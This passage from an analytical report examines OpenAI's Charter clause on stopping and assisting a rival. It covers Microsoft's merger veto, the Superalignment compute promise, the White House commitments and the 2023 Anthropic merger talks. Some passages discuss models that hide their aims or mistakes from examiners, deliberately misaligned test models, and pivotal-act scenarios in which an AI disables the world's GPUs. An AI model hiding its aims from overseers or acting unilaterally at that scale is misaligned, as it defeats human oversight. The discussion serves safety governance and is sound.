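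Amodei confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed. Amodei then read it aloud, pointing to the text, and eventually got another colleague to confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman told the *New Yorker* that he doesn't remember this.

### What is on paper and what people remember

An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, described by GeekWire, supports Amodei's recollection of the veto. Under its terms, a list of "Major Decisions" needed approval from the limited partners, who were the investors in the new company. The list included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Approval took a majority, with each partner's vote weighted by how much money it had put in. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total, so it could block a merger alone, even though it had no seat on OpenAI's board.

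Musk's lawyers chose these documents to support his case against OpenAI, so the record is partial. But a memo about voting rules is hard to distort by selection, and its date and content match Amodei's account. Microsoft also treated the approval rights as real. When OpenAI reorganized in 2025, a Microsoft executive testified that the rights covered the reorganization.

The account of Amodei defending the clause comes from his own notes. Tech Brew says they run to more than 200 pages and that he took them while he worked at OpenAI, so they are better evidence than a memory from years later. They are still one participant's record, and Amodei now runs a competitor whose brand depends on being safer than OpenAI. The remark about betrayal is a recollection, and the confrontation is the least certain part because the two men involved disagree about it and the *New Yorker* passage doesn't name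 the colleague who settled the matter.

Given the memo, an honest misunderstanding is also possible. If the provision that Amodei read aloud was worded like the memo, it may have given the power to a majority of limited partners without naming Microsoft. Someone could have read it and missed that one investor held 85% of the votes. This is a guess, since Altman has reportedly said only that he doesn't remember. These accounts don't establish that anyone added the provision to defeat the clause. Investors often ask for a say over mergers because a merger can change what they own.

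Amodei's figure of 80% is hard to defend as a description of the Charter, most of which has nothing to do with mergers. Even the clause promising to stop competing with a rival and assist it doesn't mention merging. OpenAI could have stopped training new models, sent its safety findings to the rival and let its engineers take jobs there, all without a merger. Microsoft's veto blocked the most complete kind of assistance, in which the two organizations combine their staff, technology and money. Some lesser kinds also depended on Microsoft. It supplied OpenAI's computing power, so OpenAI could hardly have lent any to a rival without Microsoft's cooperation.

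### Why an investor's veto matters

In the race model, Alder's promise makes Birch more careful only if Birch believes it. Suppose Alder's main investor badly wants to beat Birch and can stop Alder from stepping aside. If Birch expects the investor to get its way, Birch will take as few precautions as if Alder had promised nothing, even if Alder is sincere.

Microsoft had reasons to refuse. In a June 2019 email to its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its co-founder Bill Gates, Scott cited Google's progress in AI as a reason to invest in OpenAI and said he had become "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft was behind. If Google had then come close to AGI, OpenAI would have needed Microsoft's permission to merge with the company Microsoft was trying to catch. A share of Google's profits might not have persuaded Microsoft to agree. Hood expected Microsoft to earn far more from selling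 cloud computing than from the capped return on its investment, and those sales would shrink if OpenAI stopped competing.

According to Big Think, the funding agreement for investors carried a warning across the top that the principles in OpenAI's Charter took precedence. OpenAI could have argued that this obliged Microsoft to approve a merger under the clause. But a general statement of priorities doesn't obviously cancel a specific right to vote, and Microsoft could have replied that the Charter never mentions mergers. A court might have needed a year or more to decide, which is at least half of the two years in OpenAI's typical trigger.

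The deal's exception for AGI would not have helped. OpenAI's license to Microsoft covered only pre-AGI technology, and Willison explains that Microsoft's commercial rights were to end once OpenAI achieved AGI. But the stop-and-assist clause was meant for the last years before anyone had built AGI, when Microsoft's rights would still be in force. OpenAI could have asked for a similar exception under which the merger veto lapsed if the clause applied. Microsoft might have agreed without asking for much in return. Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* that Microsoft executives had few reservations about the AGI provision in 2019, when AGI seemed remote. They might have had more reservations about losing OpenAI to Google, which was easier to imagine.

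Taking the money may still have made sense. A promise to step aside matters little if the developer making it is too far behind to threaten anyone. If Birch's lead is 0.5 and Alder's enmity is 0.5, Birch can already choose total safety, and Alder's promise adds nothing. Kahn wrote that Microsoft's $1 billion gave OpenAI a "war chest" to compete with Google, Facebook and the Chinese technology companies. Without it, OpenAI might never have been close enough for its restraint to matter. Microsoft might also have consented in a real emergency, since a disaster would have harmed it too. Neither point explains why the veto had no exception for the clause, if Altman had agreed to keep the clause.

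### The departures that led to Anthropic

Amodei and his sister Daniela left OpenAI in late 2020 with nearly a dozen colleagues and founded Anthropic. In *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao connects the split to the Microsoft deal. She writes that Amodei saw Altman's lack of transparency about the deal, and his habit of telling people what they wanted to hear, as immoral behavior that could endanger humanity.

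The *Wall Street Journal* article that To Vima republished, based on interviews with current and former employees of both companies, explains the split as the result of a long struggle over power and credit, without mentioning the Microsoft deal. Amodei fought to keep Brockman off the language-model project, resented being left out of a meeting with Barack Obama, and felt that Altman played down his contributions. By March 2020 the executives were on such bad terms that Altman had them write reviews of each other, which started another fight.

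Amodei stayed for about a year and a half after he found the veto, which suggests that it was not enough by itself to make him leave. In November 2019, a few months after the deal, Altman told the board that Amodei would become vice president of research, a promotion Amodei had requested. Someone who believed that OpenAI had betrayed most of its Charter might still stay in the hope of changing the company from a stronger position.

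Both explanations involve trust. According to To Vima's article, Altman promised Amodei in 2018 that Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever would not be in charge. Amodei then learned that Altman had told those two men they could remove him if they thought he was doing a bad job. All three confirmed to the *New Yorker* that some such pact existed, although Brockman called it informal and Altman disputed how the magazine described it. The merger veto would have looked to Amodei like a repeat of this, because Altman had assured him that the clause was safe but had given Microsoft a power that undermined it.

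A later quarrel is better documented than the one over the veto. Both the *New Yorker* and the *Wall Street Journal* report that Altman accused the Amodeis of plotting against him and named another executive as his source. When that executive denied it, Altman denied having made the claim. He remembers accusing them only of "political behavior".

When Altman visited Amodei at home in late 2020 to ask him to stay, Amodei said that to do so he would have to report directly to the board, and that he couldn't work with Brockman. In his last weeks he wrote a memo that contrasted "market companies", which try to improve the world by selling products, with "public-good companies", which do safety research and address the dangers of AGI. He thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market.

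The split gave OpenAI a competitor whose founders included the clause's main advocate. The new company had a better claim than Google to being "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" in the Charter's sense. Drew reported in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that the two companies discussed a merger in 2023. The split also added another team to the race, and in the 2013 model, adding a team usually makes a disaster more likely.

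## 2023–2024: New promises to share alignment research, and the proposed merger with Anthropic

By the summer of 2023 OpenAI was competing with both Google and Anthropic, and its Charter still contained the stop-and-assist clause. That July it promised to put substantial computing power into alignment research and share the results. It also joined six other companies in promising to work toward exchanging information about AI risks. Neither promise depended on how close anyone was to AGI. In November its board considered merging with Anthropic, which came closer to what the clause describes than anything OpenAI had done before.

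### A plan to automate alignment research

On July 5, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike. The team aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, within four years. OpenAI thought such systems might arrive within the decade and said it didn't know how to control one.

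At the time, developers relied heavily on human feedback to align their models. People rated a model's answers, and training made the model more likely to give answers like those they rated highly. This method works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. A rater can judge a short summary of a news story but not a million lines of code, and OpenAI expected the method to fail once models were much smarter than their raters.

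OpenAI therefore planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use its work to align more powerful systems. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, summarized the idea as building a trustworthy researcher and using it to solve the rest of the problem. Much of the difficulty is in making the first automated researcher trustworthy, because people would have to align it themselves before they could rely on its advice about alignment.

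To do that, OpenAI needed a way to train the researcher on tasks too hard for people to grade. It would have other AI systems help with the grading, and study how a model behaves on tasks that nobody has checked. It would then run automated searches for bad behavior and for suspicious patterns inside the model. It would test those searches by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the searches caught them.

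According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023), automating alignment research was already one of the three aims of Leike's previous team at OpenAI, and most of its members moved to the new team. The deadline and the promised resources were new.

OpenAI also wrote that it planned to "share the fruits of this effort broadly" and that it saw helping to align other developers' models as an important part of the work. This language was weaker than the Charter's "commit", and OpenAI gave no schedule or list of what it would release. But OpenAI would count the problem as solved only when its evidence had convinced the wider machine learning and safety community, a standard that would be hard to meet in secret. Outsiders would probably want to inspect the methods first, especially if a working automated researcher had given OpenAI the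 kind of lead that makes a pivotal act possible.

### How much computing power OpenAI promised

OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" (computing power, mostly time on specialized chips) to the problem over four years. Leike wrote at the launch that this was "not a small amount", which was surely true for alignment research at the time.

The 20% figure is imprecise. It applied only to computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and its total later grew to 500, the promised 20 units would be only 4% of the total. OpenAI also promised the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence, and it expected many teams to work on that problem, so it could arguably count other teams' use toward the promise.

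The schedule was unclear even to the people who were supposed to benefit. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports one source's account that the Superalignment team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the amount. The source gave three possible readings, which would have produced very different budgets:

| Reading of the promise | Share due in year one | Share due in year four |
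|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% | 20% |
| 5% every year | 5% | 5% |
| 1% or 2% a year at first, the rest at the end | 1–2% | 14–17% |

Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing for three years without breaking its word.

### The White House commitments

Later in July, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the eight commitments, the second of which is about sharing information.

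The companies agreed to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to get around safeguards. An emergent capability is one that appears in a model without its developers aiming for it. "Work toward" commits the companies only to trying. They made a firmer promise to establish or join a forum to develop and adopt shared safety standards. The forum "can" also pass on news of emerging threats, but it doesn't have to. A company could therefore keep this firmer promise by joining one organization. Four of the seven companies founded one, the Frontier Model Forum, that same month.

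The second commitment mainly covers dangers and gives much less attention to remedies. If Alder discovers that a common training method trains models to hide their mistakes, it should work toward warning Birch, but it doesn't clearly have to share the fix. It might have to if the fix counts as a "best practice", a term the text doesn't define. OpenAI's Superalignment promise was broader in this respect, because its purpose was to find remedies and help other developers use them.

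Some of the other commitments also affect sharing. The companies agreed to publish reports on major new models and their safety tests, but could leave out findings on dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose. They also agreed to advance safety research and to guard the weights of unreleased models, limiting access to people whose jobs required it. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A developer that wanted to fully assist a rival might have to hand over its weights, so it would at least have to decide whether the rival's engineers qualified for access.

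None of these promises had a deadline, a penalty for breaking it, or anyone assigned to judge whether it had been kept. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" toward binding obligations, and the companies intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues took effect.

### The merger talks of November 2023

On Friday, November 17, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman from the board. The four remaining directors were Sutskever and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. McCauley later testified that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman told it, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. By the end of the weekend, the directors had talked to Anthropic about a merger.

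The best evidence about those talks comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit, in which Musk accuses Altman, OpenAI, Brockman and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk filed the suit in 2024 and that the trial began in Oakland in April 2026. Sutskever had answered lawyers' questions under oath six months earlier, and his account of the talks is in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*.

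Sutskever recalled that Toner told the other directors about the proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership on a call, on either Saturday or Sunday. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited about the idea but raised practical problems with it. Sutskever was "very unhappy" because he didn't want the merger. He described the other directors as much more supportive, and Toner as the most supportive. The discussions lasted "extremely briefly".

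Accounts differ on who approached whom. Sutskever was on both calls, but he testified that he didn't know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. Palazzolo's *Anthropic Goes It Alone* reported at the time that the board had approached Amodei as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman. According to Lopatto (2026), Toner confirmed at the trial that the board had discussed both a merger and Amodei becoming chief executive, and called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

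The Marketing AI Institute wrote that Sutskever had named Toner as the person who suggested the merger, and that she publicly disputed this. In the transcript, he says only that she brought the news to the board and seemed the keenest on the merger. The board probably made the first approach, since Palazzolo reported this within days and the board was looking for a chief executive. It is less clear which director made the approach, or who first turned the job offer into a merger proposal.

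Sutskever wasn't a neutral witness, because he had opposed the merger, still had a financial interest in OpenAI, and thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. But he and Toner agree that the board seriously considered the idea, and he gained nothing obvious by saying that his fellow directors liked it. If the directors had voted in line with the views he described, the board would have backed the merger three to one.

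### Why the talks failed

Sutskever testified that the proposal went no further after Anthropic raised "practical obstacles", but he didn't know what they were. The Marketing AI Institute suggests that they concerned the two companies' agreements with investors. This is a guess, but a reasonable one, because Microsoft could probably have blocked the merger with its 2019 veto. Amodei, who was running Anthropic by 2023, had objected to that veto while he was at OpenAI.

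OpenAI's staff were also an obstacle. Its executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return. Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, a short summary of news coverage of the trial, says the whole executive team was threatening to resign. The directors had counted on chief technology officer Mira Murati to steady the company as interim chief executive, but she became unwilling to do the job. Anthropic would have merged with a company whose staff might leave within days. Later that week, the directors agreed to reinstate Altman.

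### Whether this was a use of the clause

The outcome would have resembled what people mean by "merge and assist". OpenAI would have stopped competing with a rival that had a good claim to being safety-conscious, and put its staff and technology under that rival's leaders. The merger would also have left fewer developers in the race. In the 2013 model, if nobody knows anyone's capability and both µ and enmity are 1, going from three teams to two raises each team's safety from one third to one half.

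But the clause applies only when a rival comes close to building AGI before OpenAI, and nobody in these accounts thought Anthropic had. The board approached Anthropic because it had just fired OpenAI's chief executive. Palazzolo lists three other people the board approached about the same job: a former head of GitHub, the head of Scale AI and a co-founder of Twitch. None of them led a company that was about to build AGI before OpenAI, so the board was clearly looking for a leader, and a merger was one way to get the one it wanted.

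No one appears to have invoked the Charter either. Sutskever and Toner described the talks without mentioning it, although a director could have raised it in a conversation that neither recounted. The closest anyone seems to have come was in an exchange between Toner and OpenAI's executives. Sutskever recalled that when the executives argued that letting the company be destroyed would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner replied that it would be consistent. The Charter's clause depends on the same idea, that OpenAI's mission matters more than OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that for him the answer at that point was "definitely 'No'".

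The talks therefore don't count as a use of the clause, but they are some evidence of how hard it would be to use. A majority of the board was open to helping a rival, which skeptics would not expect, and the attempt still failed within days. The clause would also have failed without the rival's agreement, the investors' permission and staff who were willing to stay. A real use might go more smoothly if OpenAI prepared for months and its chief executive supported it, but a rival close to AGI would need OpenAI less than Anthropic did in 2023.

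The deposition also suggests that people would dispute who gets to judge a rival. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, and about Open Philanthropy's former association with Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. The lawyer also brought up an October 2023 article in which, as Sutskever recalled, Toner had criticized OpenAI and praised Anthropic. None of this shows that Toner acted improperly. But anyone who judged Anthropic to be a "value-aligned" project under the Charter could expect the same questions, because people who know enough to assess AI developers often have ties to them.

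After Altman returned, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, testified that the new directors didn't seem to have the same experience with safety. OpenAI's commitment to the clause hadn't changed, but most of the directors who had considered merging with a rival were gone.

### How Superalignment ended

The Superalignment team published at least one substantial result, a December 2023 paper on experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. Anthropic gave its nine copies of Claude the same kind of problem in 2026. A rival's researchers were therefore able to build on this line of work, as OpenAI had said it wanted.

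About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got a much smaller share through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. Its researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but OpenAI routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. The shortage kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

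Most of these sources said the problem worsened after the failed attempt to remove Altman, which Sutskever had supported. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one leader with enough influence to argue for its budget. One source disagreed and said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning. If that is right, the board crisis can't explain why OpenAI fell short.

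In May 2024 OpenAI announced that Sutskever was leaving. Leike resigned two days later and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 members to other work. Piedmont Exedra reported Campbell's testimony that the team ended in late 2024, but Kahn was writing within days of the event, so May is much more likely.

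Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on which reading is right. If the team was due 20% every year, OpenAI clearly broke its promise. If the team was due 5% a year, the answer depends on how much it received, and Kahn's sources gave no figure. If most of the computing power was due in the fourth year, OpenAI hadn't yet missed its deadline when it closed the team. OpenAI could have made these arguments, but it didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. Even under the most generous reading, if OpenAI had meant to keep its promise, it would have had little reason to keep refusing a small team's requests.

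Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike's public complaint supports their main claim. The sources had good reason to withhold their names. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements that could cost them their vested shares if they criticized the company, so the people who knew best whether it had kept its promise risked a lot of money by speaking publicly. Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it, and he promised to change it.

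Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and defended a different approach to safety, with more rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was then developing. That might have been a sensible use of its researchers. But OpenAI had promised to share the results of a four-year program to build an automated alignment researcher. That promise could help rivals only if OpenAI funded the research, and it ended the team after ten months.

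### Scoring companies on the White House commitments

Sixteen companies eventually made the White House commitments. Eight joined the original seven in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to score all sixteen companies.

The four researchers took 30 short passages from the eight commitments and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company shares information with the government. They looked for answers in material the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point if it had published enough evidence that it was doing what the passage described. Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and question, and all four discussed any disagreements.

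The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the questions, a moderate level given that they would have agreed on about half by guessing. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments. The scorers had to decide for themselves, for example, what would count as protecting children.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had had the least time. Anthropic earned all four points for labeling AI-generated audio and images because it made no models that produced them. Without those four questions, its score falls to 77%.

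The commitment on information sharing also had an average of 53%, which came from four questions:

| What the company had to show | Companies that earned the point |
|---|---|
| It shares non-public information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 |
| It belongs to a forum for safety standards | 16 of 16 |
| Its forum exchanges restricted information about risks | 7 of 16 |

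OpenAI and Anthropic earned all four points. Only they earned the point for sharing with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, examine their models. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft earned three. All sixteen companies earned at least one point because they had joined a consortium run by the same institute. Without the consortium question, the average score for information sharing would drop to 38%.

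### What a score based on public disclosure can show

Wang and colleagues gave a company a point if they found that it had published something matching the commitment. A company without a point may have broken its promise or kept it privately, since only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. The researchers acknowledge this, and note that companies can have good reasons for secrecy, particularly about how they protect their models' weights.

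The problem is worse for information sharing than for most of the other commitments. To earn the points for sharing with companies or the government, a company had to share non-public information, but there had to be public evidence that it had done so. When Meta cited its published model documentation as proof of information sharing, the researchers gave it credit for public reporting instead. A company that sent a rival confidential warnings every week would earn nothing for them if it never mentioned them in public. Yet a company could earn the point for sharing with other companies by joining an industry forum, even if it never contributed. Amazon earned that point for its membership of the Frontier Model Forum, without evidence of anything in particular that it had shared.

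OpenAI's first-place score of 83% is also a very poor measure of how well it kept its word on safety. The researchers gave it the point for advancing AI safety research, although by the end of 2024 it had disbanded the Superalignment team. They credited companies for constructive steps even when other conduct pointed the opposite way. They didn't use leaks or news reports, so Kahn's findings could not have affected the score. They also left out the 20% promise, which was consistent with the study's purpose because that promise wasn't part of the White House commitments.

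The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. Companies that had joined the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the others. Membership helped with only two of the 30 questions, which could account for at most seven points of that gap. The first seven companies to sign also did better than the eight that signed in September. The better scorers may have been large developers that were already testing their models and publishing reports about them.

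The study is better evidence about disclosure. More than a year after most of the companies signed, an outsider who searched hundreds of documents still couldn't confirm about half of what they had promised. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments, tailored to each kind of company, with a public report on progress after about six months. If OpenAI had done this for Superalignment, it would have had to publish a figure for the team's computing power in January 2024, with more than three years left to make up the shortfall.

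## The debate since 2022: Can open results make automated alignment research legitimate?

If OpenAI had regularly published figures for the Superalignment team's computing power, outsiders could have judged whether the company was keeping its promise. They could still have asked what right it had to automate alignment research, since a mistake could harm people who never agreed to the experiment. One possible answer is that the research is legitimate if the company shares the results. The appeal of this answer is clearest in comparison with the pivotal act, a more drastic plan for the first powerful AI.

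### Whether anyone must carry out a pivotal act

Yudkowsky set out the case for a pivotal act in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects AGI to kill everyone. Because GPUs are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, he expects five more developers to be able to destroy the world two years after the first one can. He argued that the leading developers would only delay this by holding back, unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide. Nor could a careful developer prevent it by building only weak, safe systems, because a careless one would soon build something stronger. He concluded that someone must use AGI to stop the others while only one or a few developers have it.

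He uses destroying the world's GPUs as an example, not a proposal, because it slightly overstates how powerful the AI would have to be and because he thinks every act that would work is too shocking for ordinary public debate. He also argues that no weak AI could stop every other developer. An AI that can do so can also do enormous damage, so its developer has to align it correctly on the first serious attempt.

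The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch had criticized this line of argument two months earlier, after hearing it from dozens of people. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch (2022) agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that some project will probably build an unsafe one if the world lets every project continue. He denied that the first developer must therefore stop the others by force. He argued that a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before AGI, and could demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders could then help regulate the technology.

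Critch also thought that planning a pivotal act would itself do harm for years beforehand. The company would need recruits who accept a hostile stance toward the rest of the world, and these recruits would struggle to work with other institutions and eventually with each other. Rivals would hear of the plan from departing staff, fear for their property and safety, and take more risks to finish first. In the 2013 race model, a threat like this would raise the rivals' enmity, which would lower the level of safety the leader can maintain.

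Critch thought humanity should have ways to disable hardware in an emergency, but that AGI developers shouldn't be the ones planning to build them. One commenter replied that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, because someone who expects the United Nations to ignore the danger gains nothing by handing it the job. This is the main point of disagreement, because people who favor a pivotal act expect governments to fail.

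Another commenter objected that the word "legitimate" in Critch's phrase "legitimate global regulatory efforts" blurs several different complaints, such as that something doesn't work or that the authorities haven't approved it. Critch agreed and instead wrote of a "broader base of consensual actors". The new wording is more precise because it identifies agreement as what a lone company lacks.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a sequel from June 2022, Critch proposed that many people and institutions could bring about the same change through many smaller acts. One of his examples was an "AI immune system", a far more secure internet with a network of devices that would shut down equipment running rogue AI. In reply, Yudkowsky asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He added that plans sound less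 scary when they are vague. Yudkowsky was right about this example, because someone still has to decide when to shut equipment down. But if several institutions must agree first, any of them can block the decision, which nobody can do when a company acts alone.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected to the whole idea in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He wrote that a company powerful enough to restrict the world's computers could also dictate everything else. He thought governments would correctly see that as a threat to their existence, and expected them to respond far more strongly than Yudkowsky assumed. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, took a middle position in *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*. She preferred the term "AI defense system", which leaves the form of the defense open but still requires an aligned AI capable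 enough to be part of it.

### Why research looked like a better first use of powerful AI

Christiano thought aligned AI systems could reduce the danger in less dramatic ways, none of which would have to be decisive alone. They could advance alignment research, show convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and use up the opportunities that a rogue AI might otherwise exploit to grow.

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made a fuller case for automated alignment research in 2022, before OpenAI turned the idea into Superalignment. He borrowed the idea of a minimum viable product, the simplest version that is good enough to use, and argued that the first automated researcher would only have to be aligned well enough to help with the next system.

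Leike thought this was practical because his field had more ideas than researchers to pursue them, and automation would let an organization turn computing power into research. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, he also said that evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. A person might be able to pick the best of a hundred proposals from an AI without being able to write any of them.

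Research also seemed a safer job for an AI than a pivotal act. To destroy the world's GPUs, an AI would have to act in a complicated environment full of people trying to stop it, and it could not practice. An AI that does alignment research doesn't need the open internet or any direct contact with the outside world. Leike added that it doesn't have to tell people everything it knows, as long as some of what it tells them is useful.

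According to Christiano, Yudkowsky argues that people couldn't verify an AI's contributions to alignment research. Christiano thinks this is probably wrong, because checking is much easier than inventing in almost every field. The agents that Chen and colleagues studied only partly support Christiano's view, because they reduced alignment failures that public tests already measure, which makes their work easy to check. Checking is harder when a system hides its aims from its examiners, because they can't trust a good result. Leike accepted that his plan would fail if people couldn't judge proposals even with AI assistance, but pointed out that they would then struggle to adopt good proposals from human researchers too.

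A commenter on the forum page for Leike's proposal, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, thought getting good alignment research out of early AI systems was about as important as doing the research directly. But they also saw "tons of ways" delegating it could fail, and wanted people to do substantial work in advance.

Leike conceded that a very similar system could advance AI capabilities faster than alignment, but he replied that other AI research would probably be automated at about the same time anyway, so his plan might not change the overall pace. That prediction may be correct, but it is a poor basis for claiming a right to go ahead, because every developer can make the same argument about the others.

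### The argument from shared results

Leike and Christiano defended automated alignment research as useful and less dangerous than the alternatives. To show that a company has the right to do it, someone would need a further argument, such as this one:

1. Research produces knowledge and does not impose an outcome on anyone.
2. If a company publishes its results, other people can check and use them.
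3. If other people can use the results, no developer has a monopoly on them.
4. A company doesn't need everyone's permission for work that imposes nothing, is open to checking and creates no monopoly.
5. Automated alignment research is therefore legitimate if the company shares the results.

Bostrom made part of this argument in 2017, when he wrote that outsiders can correct a developer's bias about the safety of its own system, and that openness makes a monopoly on AI less likely. Leike's view that evaluation is easier than generation gives another reason to think outsiders could check the results.

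The rest of the argument is a reconstruction. Christiano was comparing how realistic and how dangerous two plans were, one relying on research and the other on overwhelming power. The contrast suggests that research imposes nothing on anyone, but he was not making that claim. Neither he nor Leike claimed that openness removes the need for permission. The argument depends on that claim, because a company's work could be harmless, open and widely useful and still need permission, just as a doctor needs a patient's permission to give an excellent treatment.

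### What legitimacy requires

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, offers a useful test of when bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council have the right to rule. It distinguishes having this right from being believed to have it, since people may be mistaken. If an institution is legitimate, people have reason to support it, or at least not to interfere, even when they dislike a particular decision. They should try to reform it rather than reject it outright.

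An AI company doesn't make rules for other people, so the test doesn't fit perfectly. But a company that says its research is legitimate is similarly asking governments and rivals to leave the program alone, even if they object to some experiments. In a later lecture, Keohane adapted the same standards to places that lack both strong government and a genuine democratic public. Research inside an AI company is comparable if no public body has to approve it.

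Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. They don't think this is enough, because consent has to be substantially voluntary, and a weak country that would suffer badly outside the WTO hardly has a free choice about joining. They also doubt that voters who have consented in a very general way to be governed have thereby consented to everything officials do.

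They divide accountability into three parts: standards that the institution must meet, information about whether it meets them, and someone who can penalize it if it doesn't. It also matters who can impose the penalty. They wrote that the World Bank was highly accountable to its largest donors, which did little for the people its rules affected. An AI company may likewise be highly accountable to its investors.

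Transparency requires information that people can get at a reasonable cost, understand, and have a reason to act on, so putting documents online is not enough. The information must also reach critics who want to change the standards themselves. Buchanan and Keohane suggested borrowing from administrative law, where an agency publishes a proposed rule and takes comments before adopting it. The equivalent for automated research would be to publish the plan for an experiment, and the reasons for believing the experiment is safe, before the agents start work.

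The institution must also provide benefits that people couldn't otherwise get. Its legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible alternative would do much better. Buchanan and Keohane add that it must not persist in serious injustice, and that its conduct must not differ egregiously from its stated goals. A company that promised computing power for safety research and then routinely refused it would have trouble meeting this last condition.

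They treat most of these conditions as matters of degree and allow for emergencies. An institution that fails one or two might still be legitimate if there is no feasible alternative, the situation without it is grim, and it has the means and the will to improve. A company automating alignment research would probably claim this exception by arguing that a careless rival will otherwise build dangerous AI first. Someone planning a pivotal act would make the same argument, but other people can't reverse the destruction of their computers the way they can reject a published finding.

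### Three ways to handle the results

Instead of publishing its results, a company could give them only to rivals and governments, or keep them internal and let outside inspectors examine the work. The table compares these three arrangements on the conditions above.

| Condition | Publish everything | Share with rivals and governments | Keep results internal, with outside inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
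| Consent | Nobody has to agree before the research starts | Governments can agree or refuse, if the company asks them first | Inspectors can refuse on the public's behalf, if a law gives them that power |
| Accountability | Anyone can criticize, but critics can't impose a penalty | Governments can impose penalties, while rivals have their own interests | Strong if inspectors can stop the work, weak if the company can dismiss them |
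| Transparency | Broad, but only after the work is done | Limited to the recipients | Limited to the inspectors, who can watch the work as it happens |
| Benefit to those affected | Available to anyone able to use the results | Reaches the main developers, and the public only through them | Mostly limited to the company's own systems |

Publication does best on transparency and benefit, and it gives independent critics evidence to examine. Buchanan and Keohane put great weight on such critics. Officials who know that many outside groups each have some of the information can't predict when someone will combine it, so they have a reason to behave well at all times. Inspectors, by contrast, could become too friendly with the company they inspect, and rivals who receive private findings may prefer not to share them further.

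Inspection better protects people while the research is under way. A company could combine the two by letting inspectors approve and watch the research, then publishing whatever is safe to publish. It would have to hold back some dual-use findings under any of the three arrangements.

### The danger comes before the results

The weakest part of the argument from shared results is its claim that research imposes nothing on others. Unlike a mathematician, whose proof endangers nobody, an AI company has to train and run powerful systems to get its findings, and those systems could do harm before there is anything to publish.

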